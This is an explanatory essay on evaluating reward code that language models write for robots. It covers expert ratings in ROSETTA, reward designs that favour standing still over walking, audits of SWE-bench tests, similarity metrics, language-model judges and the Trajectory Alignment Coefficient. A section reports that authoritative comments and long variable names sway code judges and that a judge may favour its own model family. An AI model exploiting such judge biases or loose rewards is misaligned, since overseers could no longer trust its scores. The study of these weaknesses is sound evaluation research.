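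Bad ratings probably do cluster, since an obscure request may be hard to interpret, plan and code. But clustering can't fully explain the published cascading score of 78.6. The long-task interpretations averaged 5.6 out of 7, a loss of 1.4 points per request, and no request can lose more than 6. Even if the losses fell on as few requests as possible, about 23% of requests would have the lowest interpretation rating. If the other 77% were perfect in interpretation, planning and coding, the cascading score would be about 77.

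This calculation assumes that the researchers divided each rating by 7, as the averages of exactly 5.6, 6.3 and 5.8 suggest. If they set the lowest rating to zero instead, the limit rises to 80.0. A score of 78.6 would then be possible, but only if almost every request that lost points for its code also received nearly the lowest rating for interpretation.

The rest of the gap must come from exclusions. According to a note to the table, the cascading score leaves out requests that the experts found difficult to interpret. Elsewhere the paper explains that the score generally covers only preferences the experts considered reasonable, because errors compound quickly. The table doesn't give the number of exclusions. The headline figure of 78% semantic match therefore describes the clearer requests, while the 86% figure for satisfied annotators, reported beside it, covers all 116.

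The exclusions probably relied on the form's last question, which asked experts who had given at least one rating below 7 how far difficult wording was to blame. If so, an obscure request with three perfect ratings could not have been excluded. Removing only requests with at least one lower rating tends to raise the average, even if every expert answers honestly.

Leaving out unclear requests removes the cases that matter most to someone who wants to know whether a robot will follow ordinary speech. It would be fairer to report separate scores for all requests and for the clear ones, with the number of requests in each group.

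Multiplying the ratings also treats each one as a fraction of meaning preserved, which it isn't. An expert might use 6 out of 7 to mean "fine, with a small reservation", but three such ratings, each divided by 7, multiply to 63%. The product also can't exceed its lowest factor, so it can't reflect cases where the code repairs a gap in the plan and ends up closer to the request than the plan was. The three separate averages are therefore more informative than the cascading score.

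### Where two experts may disagree

One of the published examples shows how much an expert has to decide. An annotator asked for the ball to go to the right by one target's width, and ROSETTA's code included these lines:

```
shift = tgt_rad + ball_rad
goalp = tgt.pos() + [0, shift, 0]
```

The first line adds the target's radius to the ball's radius, and the second moves the goal by that distance. One target's width is twice the target's radius, so the code is literally correct only if the ball and target are the same size. With invented radii of 10 cm for the target and 4 cm for the ball, the request would mean 20 cm, but the code would move the goal 14 cm. The ball would then sit beside the target, touching its edge, which could well be what the speaker had in mind. Experts might therefore disagree about whether this is an arithmetic error or a sensible interpretation.

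The word "right" is also hard to check. The simulator's documentation assigns the second coordinate to the left-and-right axis and warns that programmers typically confuse it with the front-and-back axis. A positive number could mean right or left to the person who watched the video, depending on where the camera was. A good programmer who doesn't know this simulator could read the two lines carefully and still miss an error in direction.

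Expertise in robotics doesn't reveal what the speaker meant either. If an expert and the annotator understand "one target's width" differently, the annotator is right by definition. The experts had the video as context but couldn't ask the annotator questions, so their ratings measure whether ROSETTA interprets a sentence as a roboticist would. For most requests, that interpretation is probably close to what the speaker meant. ROSETTA's taxonomy describes truly ambiguous requests, meaning those that remain open to interpretation even with the context, as rare.

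Experts who agree about the code can also give it different scores, because the printed form has a scale from 1 to 7 but doesn't describe what a 3 or a 5 means. One expert might take a point off for each flaw, and another might start from 4 and adjust by general impression. Defining the scores would help. For the last translation, 7 might mean that the expert would use the code unchanged, 5 that a number in the code needs adjusting, 3 that a term is missing or wrong, and 1 that the code rewards something else.

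If several experts rate the same code, their agreement indicates how much of this noise there is. Srivastava and colleagues had five annotators, but in describing recruitment they say only that the experts volunteered. Neither the results table nor the metric definitions include a measure of agreement, so readers can't tell whether a difference such as 84.6 against 82.9 reflects the code or the choice of rater.

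Srivastava and colleagues chose expert ratings because reward code is long and hard to evaluate objectively, but they name the reliance on experts as a key limitation. They suggest that analytic or learned measures may be cheaper and more objective.

Some mismatches between the code and the request are deliberate. For the short tasks, ROSETTA's planning instructions forbid any stage that asks the robot to let go of an object, because releasing is hard for robots to learn. If an annotator asks the robot to release a sphere, a plan that follows the instructions must leave that step out. An expert should mark the step as missing. One who knows why the rule exists might be more generous, but the rating would then partly reflect how easy the reward is to optimize, not only whether it matches the request.

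### Weights and totals

Reading is good at finding missing or reversed terms. It is much worse at showing what several terms do together.

An expert who checked the walking reward in *Residual Reward Models* for forward velocity, upright posture and height would find all three, but together they rewarded the robot for not walking. The system adds a second, learned reward to the first, and this correction had to cancel part of the original before it could contribute anything.

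For example, suppose posture, height and velocity each earn a robot up to 1 point per step. A robot that stands still earns 2 points, one for posture and one for height. A robot that is learning to walk sways and dips, so it might earn 0.6 for posture, 0.6 for height and 0.5 for velocity, a total of 1.7. Every term encourages something the speaker wants, but the robot loses reward when it starts to walk. A skilled walker could earn nearly 3, so the best policy still walks, but training may settle on standing still before it finds that policy.

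People who write rewards make the same kind of mistake. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal and led to unintended behaviour. The researchers also watched experts write rewards for a small grid world with food and water in different places. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it should spend as much time as possible not hungry.

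The experts typically considered each situation in isolation and gave it a number for how good it seemed. Booth and colleagues found that this produced rewards that didn't specify the task, because a learning algorithm maximises the total over time. Suppose that being fed and watered earns 1, being hungry but not thirsty earns 0.5, and anything else earns 0. These numbers look reasonable one at a time. But an agent that stays beside the water earns about 25 over 50 steps without ever eating. An agent that travels back and forth might spend 15 steps fed and watered, 15 hungry but not thirsty, and 20 thirsty, which earns only 22.5. (The numbers are invented.)

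Booth and colleagues also found that experts fitted their rewards to the learning algorithm they were using, so a reward that trained well with one algorithm could do poorly with another. This is a reason not to assume that expert-written code is correct when it serves as a reference reward. It also casts some doubt on expert readers, who may apply the same step-by-step habit to someone else's code.

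Knox and colleagues had earlier proposed a more systematic way to read rewards in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They applied eight sanity checks to 19 publications that use reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, including every such paper they had found at leading robotics and machine learning venues, and found several recurring design problems. A reader with only the text can check for outcomes that the reward leaves out or counts twice, and for missing information about the discount factor or the rule for ending an episode. Other checks require the reader to work out consequences, such as whether the reward ranks two journeys in the order that people would.

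One check turns a weight into a risk that people can judge. Suppose that a car earns 1 for completing a trip, loses 10 for a crash and gets 0 for staying parked. A penalty ten times the size of the prize may look cautious. If the car crashes with probability $p$, its expected reward for driving is

$$(1-p) - 10p = 1 - 11p,$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is below 1/11. This reward therefore favours driving over staying parked even if the car crashes on 9% of its trips. To make the car stay parked unless it crashes on fewer than one trip in 100,000, the penalty would have to be about 100,000. (These figures are invented too.) Few people could see this by looking at the number 10, but almost anyone can see that a 9% chance of a crash is unacceptable.

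The same approach works for robots that follow spoken requests. On a form, an expert could work out how many steps the robot can save by speeding before a penalty of 0.5 outweighs the benefit, instead of judging whether that penalty fairly expresses "slow it down". The expert would need a calculator and the settings that the penalty doesn't include.

These checks take effort and don't scale easily. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also concerns self-driving cars, found no comprehensive framework for validating reward functions apart from this manual one. In particular, it judges that checking by hand whether a reward accidentally encourages bad behaviour is impractical in a domain as complex as driving. It suggests starting with software that generates critical traffic situations automatically. A tabletop with one ball and one target has far fewer situations,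 so a careful expert can probably do more there, but the examples above involve only two or three terms.

It would also help to test whether readers understand the code. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed ways to assess how well people understand a reward function, and an experiment to compare ways of explaining one. ROSETTA's form doesn't check whether experts understand the code. It could have shown each expert two short trajectories and asked which one the code scores higher. Experts who answer incorrectly probably shouldn't rate the code.

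### Audits of software tests

Experts have read far more code of a related kind. In the SWE-bench benchmark, a language model is given a written report of a problem in a real software project and has to fix it. A set of tests determines whether the fix is acceptable. The report is like a stated preference and the tests are like a success condition, so experts who audit the tests are judging whether a program that grades work matches a request in ordinary language.

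*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes such an audit, which OpenAI organised in 2024. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to examine 1,699 problems, and three developers rated each one. They scored the clarity of the report and the fairness of the tests from 0 to 3, using a written description of each level. OpenAI took the most severe of the three ratings and counted a 2 or 3 as a serious fault. By this standard, 38.3% of the reports were too vague, and 61.1% of the problems had tests that might reject a valid fix. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the problems for these and other faults, then selected 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified.

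These percentages depend on the rule for combining ratings. Suppose that each of three developers has a 20% chance of calling an acceptable set of tests seriously unfair, and that they err independently. The chance that at least one does so is $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%. Taking the most severe rating therefore exaggerates how common faults are, though it makes sense when the goal is a clean benchmark and there are plenty of problems to spare. Averaging can understate faults, because two raters who miss one can outweigh the rater who saw it.

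Many faults remained after this strict screening, in which three developers examined every problem. In February 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, described by The Decoder in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. It covered 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of them, or 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen these 138 because models often failed them, so flawed tests should be more common there than in the rest of the benchmark. Still, those 82 problems mean that at least 16% of the whole benchmark was flawed. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, are broken.

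These audits suggest that one careful reading isn't enough. ROSETTA's experts rated a full translation from speech to code and had less to work with than the software developers, so they probably missed faults too. The second audit also shows that it's worth rereading cases that capable systems repeatedly fail, because the fault may be in the program that scores them. In reward design, that would mean rereading any code whose best policy passes the code's own success test but leaves the annotator dissatisfied.

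Reward code can also have a similar type of fault to a software test. A test may require a detail that the bug report never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so reject a valid fix. Reward code likewise adds a detail when it turns "slow it down" into a limit of 0.02. But a developer can often write a test without adding such a detail, whereas reward code needs some number.

Specific criteria may make reading more reliable. In *Agentic Rubrics*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had a language model explore a software project and write a checklist for the problem at hand, then used it to score proposed fixes without running any tests. When one fix passes the benchmark's tests and another fails, the passing fix gets the higher score about 89% of the time. They also report that the checklists revealed faults that the tests missed. The evaluation is their own, and it used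 SWE-bench Verified, so some of the tests they treated as correct were probably flawed. Still, a checklist tailored to each request is a plausible improvement on ROSETTA's form, which asked the same general questions about every request.

Reward code for a preference about behaviour is in some respects harder to audit than SWE-bench tests. Each SWE-bench problem comes with the fix that the project's developers accepted, and an auditor can also examine fixes that failed the tests. If one of those plainly solves the problem, the tests are wrong. An expert reading reward code for a new request has no accepted solution and usually no other attempts to compare.

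An auditor can consider software tests one at a time, because each one determines whether finished work passes. The terms of a reward function interact, so a small error in one weight may have no effect or may change which behaviour is best. Software developers can also usually settle a dispute about a fix by checking what the program is supposed to do, but if two roboticists disagree about whether a robot is now slow enough, only the person who made the request can settle it.

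## Comparing the texts by machine

Experts need time to judge each pair of sentence and program. A computer can compare the two texts in seconds, without a simulator or a training run, but the comparison is useful only if it reflects their meaning. There are four main ways to do it, and most of the evidence for them comes from code unrelated to rewards.

| Method | What it compares | Where the evidence comes from |
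|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | The reward code with a reference program | Translation and ordinary programs; on reward code, only the detection of near-duplicates |
| Checklist | The reward code with a list of things the preference requires | Fixes for software bugs |
| Back-translation | A description of the code in words with the preference | A related step in RF-Agent, which summarizes its own finished code |
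| Language-model judge | The reward code with the preference directly | Mostly ordinary programs |

### Similarity to a reference program

BLEU, a score devised for machine translation, measures how many short runs of tokens in one text also occur in a reference text. CodeBLEU builds on BLEU and also compares the two programs' syntax and data flow (which variables feed into which). CodeBERTScore uses a neural network to represent each token as a list of numbers that depends on its context, so two names for the same quantity can count as similar. Each score's developers tested it on translation or ordinary programs.

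The speed penalty with its sign reversed shows how badly such a score can go wrong. Measured against ROSETTA's original three lines, it gets a BLEU score of 0.88 out of 1. The following line has exactly the same effect as the original three, and it scores 0.51:

```
rew = rew - 0.5 * (norm(st[:,7:10]) > 0.02)
```

These figures count each name, number and symbol as one token. CodeBLEU might not detect the reversed sign any better, because the reward still depends on the same variables.

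A newly typed request has no reference program, and where a reference exists, it is only one of many correct answers. *ALRM* (2026), which evaluates language models that plan a robot's actions, avoids direct comparison for this reason. A robot told to move all objects to the basket, for example, can move them in any order. The researchers instead gave a language-model judge the instruction, a reference sequence and the proposed sequence, and asked it to score the proposed sequence 0, 1 or 2.

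Some systems do apply similarity scores to reward code before any simulation, but they compare a language model's attempts with one another. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, had a model write several reward functions for the same task and split each one into components, such as a term for speed. Two components count as the same if either their textual or their semantic similarity is above 0.95. The uncertainty of a component is then

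$$U = 1 - \frac{\text{number of samples with a matching component}}{\text{number of samples}}.$$

The system drops duplicates and runs more simulations to tune the uncertain candidates. It needed about 52% as many simulations as Eureka to reach its best rewards, although part of that reduction comes from a better method of tuning the numbers.

This is a sensible way to avoid training on the same reward twice, but it doesn't measure whether the code matches the request. A misreading shared by 14 of 16 samples has an uncertainty of only 0.125. Rare components aren't necessarily wrong either. Yang and colleagues found that components with uncertainty above 0.9 were often ideas human designers hadn't used, and that removing them made the trained policies worse. The threshold could also merge opposites. The speed penalty and its reversed version differ in one character out of 62, so they are 98%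 similar by a simple character count.

*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) reports that a similar filter cut training iterations by 20%. Its method follows that of Yang and colleagues so closely that the result adds little independent support.

### A walking reward that passes a checklist

To use a checklist, a person or a language model lists what the preference requires and then looks for each item in the code. This method needs no reference program. Like an expert reader, it can miss a fault in how the terms combine when all of them are present.

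The walking reward in *Residual Reward Models* is a good test. The researchers gave GPT-5 the simulator's source code, without the benchmark's own reward, and a one-line task: "The robot Walker is required to walk normally." They asked for five candidates and kept the one that executed best. With $v$ for forward speed in metres per second, $h$ for torso height in metres and $z$ for uprightness (1 when the torso is vertical), the code computes

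$$R = e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{v-1}{0.25}\right)^2} + 0.5\cdot\frac{1+z}{2} + 0.5\,e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{h-1.2}{0.2}\right)^2}.$$

The code would pass every item on a checklist that tested whether the reward depends on speed, uprightness and height, whether each term rises as the robot approaches its target, and whether the targets match the simulator's constants of 1 metre per second and 1.2 metres.

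To find the problem, a reader has to put numbers into the formula. The benchmark's reward multiplies a posture score by a speed score,

$$R_{\text{benchmark}} = R_{\text{stand}}\cdot\frac{5R_{\text{move}}+1}{6},$$

where $R_{\text{move}}$ equals the speed up to 1 metre per second and stays at 1 beyond that. For a robot with perfect posture, the two rewards come to:

| Forward speed (m/s) | GPT-5's reward (maximum 2) | Benchmark reward (maximum 1) |
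|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 1.01 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Standing still earns half of the maximum under GPT-5's reward and a sixth under the benchmark's. The bigger problem is at low speeds, where a robot begins to learn. Going from 0 to 0.25 metres per second adds about 0.01 to GPT-5's reward, and a 4-centimetre drop in the torso cancels that gain. Under the benchmark's reward, the same increase in speed more than doubles the score, even with the drop.

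*Residual Reward Models* concludes that this reward "actively rewards not locomoting". That fits early training but not the goal, since walking at 1 metre per second earns twice as much as standing still. Training on walking tasks was slower with this type of reward than with a simple reward for an upright torso, when the learned correction was added to both. The researchers tested initial rewards without the correction only on robot-arm tasks, so it isn't clear whether a walker trained only on GPT-5's reward would ever leave its starting position.

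The penalty for walking too fast is harder to classify. A robot moving at 2 metres per second earns no more reward than one that stands still, which is an error by the benchmark's standard. But GPT-5 had been asked for a robot that walks normally, and 2 metres per second is closer to a jog. The penalty may therefore be a reasonable interpretation of the request, though "normally" hardly implies that jogging is as bad as not moving.

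A better checklist would include a question about total reward, such as whether a slow, slightly unsteady step earns more than standing still. A language model could do the arithmetic this requires by running the function on a few invented states, but it would then be testing the code's output rather than comparing texts.

### Translating the code back into words

In back-translation, a language model that hasn't seen the preference describes in ordinary language what the reward code encourages. A person or another model then compares the description with the preference. This lets the person who made the request take part even if they can't read code.

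This should work best when the code has the wrong goal. When ROSETTA misread the request to spin the ball in place, a description such as "turn the ball so that it moves to the goal" would probably have exposed the error before training. An accurate description of the speed penalty would mention the speed of an object in the scene, which might prompt the speaker to say they meant the arm.

Back-translation is less useful for the walking reward. A natural summary would be "walk forward at about 1 metre per second, stay upright and keep the torso at about 1.2 metres". That sounds like an excellent match for walking normally, because it leaves out the weights and doesn't mention that the code adds its terms together. Asking for more detail helps only up to a point, because a description that includes every coefficient just restates the program in a less convenient form.

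The translator can also copy a claim instead of checking it. In GPT-5's code, a comment above each term states its purpose, so a model could write a good summary from the comments alone. Removing the comments before translation would make the test stricter, as would asking about the code's consequences, such as which behaviour earns the most reward and what a robot earns for doing nothing.

### Short code and faithful code

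Some measures of code don't involve the preference at all. Field, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Touch*, had language models write rewards for a four-fingered robot hand that rotates objects by touch. They compared the results with a reward that experts had engineered for the same task, using the number of simulator variables, the number of lines and a measure called Halstead volume. This last one is

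$$V = N\log_2 n,$$

where $N$ is the total number of operators and operands in the program and $n$ is the number of different ones.

| | Human-written | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 66 | 8 | 7 | 12 |
| Lines of code | 111 | 35 | 24 | 43 |
| Halstead volume | 2,576 | 317 | 370 | 994 |
| Best rotations per episode, simulated | 4.92 | 5.46 | 5.48 | 5.26 |
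| Average rotations per episode, real hand | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.37 |

Field and colleagues present the first three rows as evidence that the generated rewards are easier to interpret, which is reasonable because an expert can check 24 lines more thoroughly than 111. But none of these measures can show that the code expresses the right goal, and an empty reward function would do best on all three. The last line of the speed penalty, for example, has five operators and operands, all different, so its Halstead volume is $5\log_2 5$, or about 11.6. Reversing the sign or changing 0.5 to 500 doesn't change that figure.

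Code length doesn't reliably predict performance either. All three generated rewards are shorter than the human-written one and did better on average, but the longest of the three led to the most rotations on the real hand. Three programs are too few to establish a trend.

Field and colleagues also report the correlation between the generated rewards and the human-written one, which was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the best reward from each of five language models, including the three in the table. Correlation comes closer to measuring meaning, but a low value is hard to interpret, because harmless shaping can lower a raw correlation and the human-written reward isn't necessarily right. In simulation, the generated rewards produced more rotations than the human-written one but shorter episodes, with the hand holding on for about 24 seconds instead of 27. Whether that trade is acceptable depends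 on what the person wanted, which the correlation doesn't measure.

### Judges with and without execution results

A language-model judge can read the preference and the reward code directly, along with the simulator's documentation and a rating scale. Unlike a similarity score, it can recognize that two different programs do the same thing. It can also do the arithmetic in the walking example, though it may not attempt it. The best large test of how often such judges are right covers programs in general, not reward code specifically.

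In *BIGCODEARENA*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a website where people ask for a program and receive two versions from anonymous language models. The site runs both programs so the user can try them before voting for the better one. In five months it collected more than 14,000 conversations, covering web pages, games, diagrams, artistic code, scientific computing and problem solving. The researchers kept the 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two turns and in which the code had been run.

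They then asked 15 language models to predict these votes by choosing the first program, the second or a tie. The models received the conversation and the code, and in one of two conditions they also received the execution results, such as text output or a screenshot. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Judge | Code only | Code and execution results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% |
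| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 44.2% | 46.2% |

No judge reached 60% from the code alone. Execution results raised the scores of 13 of the 15 judges by 1.7 to 9.2 percentage points. The gains were especially large for diagrams, where Qwen2.5-VL-72B went from 56.4% to 76.5%. The two InternVL3 models got worse, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to difficulty combining text with images.

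The 60% figure may understate how well a language model can judge reward code. The voters had seen the programs run, so they based their votes partly on information that a judge with only the code didn't have. They were also choosing the better program overall, so an attractive page could win even if both versions did what the user had asked. Some pairs must have been close enough that people would disagree. Rating one short reward function against one sentence could be easier than choosing between two programs. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better at both tasks.

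In another respect, reward code could be harder to judge. Running a web page's code produces the page the user wanted, but running reward code produces a number, and the behaviour appears only after training. The equivalent of a screenshot is therefore a rollout, and judging with simulation results is a different kind of test from comparing texts. The finding that judges lose accuracy when they have to imagine what code will do does carry over, and reward code leaves more to imagine than a web page does.

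### What sways a judge

A judge can also change its verdict because of details that have no effect on what a program does. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested this in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go by making superficial changes to programs and asking judges whether the code was correct. Longer variable names, claims of authority and comments that vouch for the code all made favourable verdicts more likely. Even slightly longer variable names had this effect, and the bias grew with their length. Comments that misdescribed the task tended to have the opposite effect. Every judge in the study was highly susceptible, and the problem persisted after the researchers tried to mitigate it.

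This matters for reward code because language models tend to write it with descriptive names and reassuring comments. A judge that gives credit for the explanations in those comments is partly grading the writer's confidence. In ROSETTA's apple-picking failure, a comment gave a plausible reason for the wrong gripper height. In *Text2Touch*, o3-mini added long comments justifying the weight it chose for each term.

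*Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes how to isolate several of these effects when a judge compares two programs. To test for length bias, the researchers keep the code identical and attach a long note defending one version. To test the effect of confidence, they make one version's comments assertive, with phrases such as "definitely handles edge cases". They also test whether a judge favours code from its own model family, since a similar style may make that code seem better.

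Self-preference is a particular risk in reward design, where it's convenient to have the same model write the code and judge it. *RDA* (2026), a reward design system whose evaluator rates videos of trained policies, uses GPT-4.1 as the evaluator instead of GPT-5 to reduce this bias. This is only a partial remedy because both models come from OpenAI and may share tendencies. Zhuo and colleagues took a similar precaution in a second benchmark, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. They removed that model from the rankings but kept other Claude models, two of which tied for second place. Those two may well have merited that rank, but the design can't rule out favouritism. A judge from another company would be a better safeguard against a shared style, though it could still misread the request in the same way as the model that wrote the code.

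The order in which a judge sees two candidates can also affect its answer. The usual precaution is to ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and treat inconsistent answers as a tie. This is easy to do but doubles the computation. Rating one program at a time avoids the problem, but the scoring standard may then drift from one program to the next.

Removing comments and replacing variable names with neutral ones would limit several of these biases, but some names in reward code are needed to understand it. A reader can't interpret `st[:,7:10]` without documentation that links those columns to the velocity of a particular object. A fair test would keep the simulator's documentation and remove only the comments and names that the reward code's author added.

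### Ratings before training

The most useful evidence would come from having a language model rate reward code before training, then comparing its ratings with how the trained policies behave. No preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to report such a comparison for a model given only the text.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) has a language model label preferences based on a description of an objective, and its system, EARS, builds a reward function from those labels. In nearly all settings, this function was closer to the benchmark's true reward than one a language model had written directly. The exception was a traffic task with a realistic description. The results suggest that language models may be better at choosing between options than at writing a formula, which would be encouraging for using them as judges. But the model in EARS never rates reward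 code, and the evaluation compares reward functions with each other rather than with the description.

A judge would also need to be quite accurate to replace training runs, because good candidates may be rare. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* found that the average candidate fails and that it takes several runs to find a good one. Suppose that 20 out of 100 candidates are good and a judge is right about 80% of them, whether good or bad. It passes 16 good candidates and 16 bad ones, so only half of those it passes are good. Those 32 would still need training runs to tell them apart, but training 32 candidates instead of 100 would save a lot of computation.

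Until someone does such a study, planting errors is an easy way to check a judge. A researcher can take reward code that experts accept and reverse a sign, multiply a threshold by ten, apply a speed limit to the wrong object or turn a product of terms into a sum. The judge's rating should fall each time. The researcher can also rename variables, rewrite the comments and split one line into three, which should leave the rating unchanged. A judge that fails either test isn't ready to rate reward code, though passing both doesn't show that a judge understands what people mean.

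## Running the reward code on recorded behaviour, without training

A language-model judge that reads reward code has to imagine what the code will do. Running the code on recorded trajectories replaces some of that imagining with arithmetic. The program computes a reward at every recorded step, and an evaluator checks whether the resulting returns put the trajectories in the order that a person would. (A video alone isn't enough, because the code needs the recorded positions, velocities and actions.)

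Nobody trains a policy, so a failure of the learning algorithm can't make good code look bad. The method also tests weights and totals, which people reading the code tend to miss. The main fault in GPT-5's walking reward is that a robot can earn more by standing still than by taking slow, slightly unsteady steps. Running the code on a recording of each behaviour would have exposed this.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

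Muslimani and colleagues turned this check into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person compares trajectories in pairs and marks one as better or both as equally good. The evaluator compares the same pairs by their returns and computes

$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward code agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts the pairs tied only by the reward, and $Y_0$ counts those tied only by the person. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings. It runs from −1, when the code reverses every pair, to 1, when it matches every pair.

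Suppose a person picks a winner in each of 10 pairs. The code agrees on 7, disagrees on 2 and gives equal returns in 1. The coefficient is

$$\frac{7-2}{\sqrt{(7+2+1)(7+2+0)}} = \frac{5}{\sqrt{90}} \approx 0.53.$$

Without ties, the coefficient is twice the share of agreements, minus 1, so code that gets 80% of the pairs right scores 0.6. The formula penalizes ties only lightly. Code that orders 5 of 10 pairs correctly and ties the other 5 scores $5/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.71. Code that returns the same number for everything has no score, because the formula becomes 0/0.

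The person doesn't have to compare every pair, and the items can be gambles as well as single trajectories. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Driving that ends in a crash 10% of the time has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rank it below. The reward orders the other five pairs correctly, which gives a coefficient of 0.67. The formula weights every pair equally, so this mistake lowers the coefficient no more than misordering two almost identical trips would.

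The coefficient depends only on how the returns rank the trajectories, so multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change it. In a task that never ends, adding a constant at every step doesn't change it either, and potential-based shaping doesn't if the trajectories in each pair share the same distribution of starting states. If the starting states differ, shaping can reverse the ranking. For example, if one trajectory earns 8 from a starting state with potential 0 and another earns 10 from a starting state with potential 5, shaping subtracts those potentials and the returns become 8 and 5.

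Shaping can still affect the score because recordings end. With the discount factor of 0.99 and 200-step episodes used in the 2025 experiments, about 13% of the final state's potential remains in the return.

### Practitioners with and without the score

In the 2025 study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for the grid world with food and water. They first reviewed a ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips. They then made choices under three conditions: with only the reward functions, with the coefficients added, and with both the coefficients and a plot of where the rankings differed. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen function performed better.

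Participants were correct 65% of the time with only the reward functions, 93% with the coefficients and 95% with the plot too. Their average workload rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficients and 1.83 with both. They also took roughly half as long, but that difference wasn't statistically significant, and it excludes the time needed to rank the trajectories.

This was a fairly easy test of the coefficient. The researchers presented the ranking as a domain expert's, but they had generated it from the number of steps the agent spent not hungry, and they used the same measure to decide which reward function was better. The gap was also large in 11 of the 12 pairs, where agents trained with one function averaged fewer than 2 steps not hungry and agents trained with the other averaged between about 30 and 52.

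Even so, the differences weren't obvious from the reward functions. Two of them differed in only one of their four numbers, and changing it from 0 to 1.5 cut the average from about 32 steps to 1.2. That number is probably the reward for being hungry but not thirsty, so raising it would encourage the agent to stay beside the water.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which 11 practitioners were asked to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft should land between two flags. This time the preferences came from one of the researchers, who compared 148 pairs of video clips without seeing rewards or other numbers. Participants reviewed 15 of those pairs.

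Each time they changed the weights, all participants immediately saw the new returns for both trajectories in each pair. Six also saw the coefficient, while the other five would have had to count the agreements themselves. People in the two groups revised their weights 44 and 50 times on average, which would have been impractical if each revision had required training.

The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights. Agents landed on the pad in 63% of test episodes for the group that saw the coefficient and 20% for the other group (p = 0.04, one-sided). Workload ratings were 2.8 for the first group and 4.1 for the second. The groups were small, and one person accounts for the second group's entire 20%, so another success in that group would have doubled its average.

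The individual results show how well the score predicted success:

| Coefficient of final weights | Landings on the pad | Participant saw the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0% | No |
| 0.41 | 0% | No |
| 0.42 | 0% | Yes |
| 0.61 | 0% | No |
| 0.62 | 100% | Yes |
| 0.64 | 99% | No |
| 0.68 | 0% | No |
| 0.73 | 17% | Yes |
| 0.75 | 60% | Yes |
| 0.76 | 100% | Yes |
| 0.81 | 99% | Yes |

All three coefficients below 0.5 corresponded to complete failure, and the three highest corresponded to success rates of at least 60%. Coefficients between 0.61 and 0.73 predicted the success rate poorly.

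The two sets of weights that scored 0.62 and 0.68 were similar. Both gave −10 for a crash and 10 for a safe landing, with the same weights for approaching the pad and for leg contact. But the set that scored 0.68 penalized tilting ten times as heavily and also subtracted 0.1 for each step in which an engine fired. At that rate, 200 extra firings cancel the 20-point advantage of landing over crashing, which may be why no agent trained on those weights landed on the pad.

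The participant who scored 0.73 gave 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. That reward ranks many of the failures equally, which the formula allows, but it is hard to learn from because an untrained agent rarely lands. The 17% success rate may therefore reflect the difficulty of optimizing the reward, which the coefficient isn't meant to measure.

### Rankings from successes and demonstrations

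Asking a person to compare trajectories takes time, so some systems use an existing ranking. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, rank successful attempts at a task above failed ones. Their system, CARD, has GPT-4 write reward code, trains a policy on it and keeps the resulting trajectories. After GPT-4 revises the code, CARD runs the new version on those trajectories before deciding whether to train again.

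This check is called Trajectory Preference Evaluation. In its strict form, code passes if every successful trajectory has a higher average reward per step than every failed one:

$$\min_{\tau \in \text{successes}} \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;>\; \max_{\tau \in \text{failures}} \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_t \gamma^t r_t.$$

In practice, CARD accepts code that reaches 80% accuracy. If the code fails, CARD skips training and sends GPT-4 feedback on how often successes outscored failures, with details of two trajectories. If the code passes, CARD trains a policy and adds the new trajectories to its collection.

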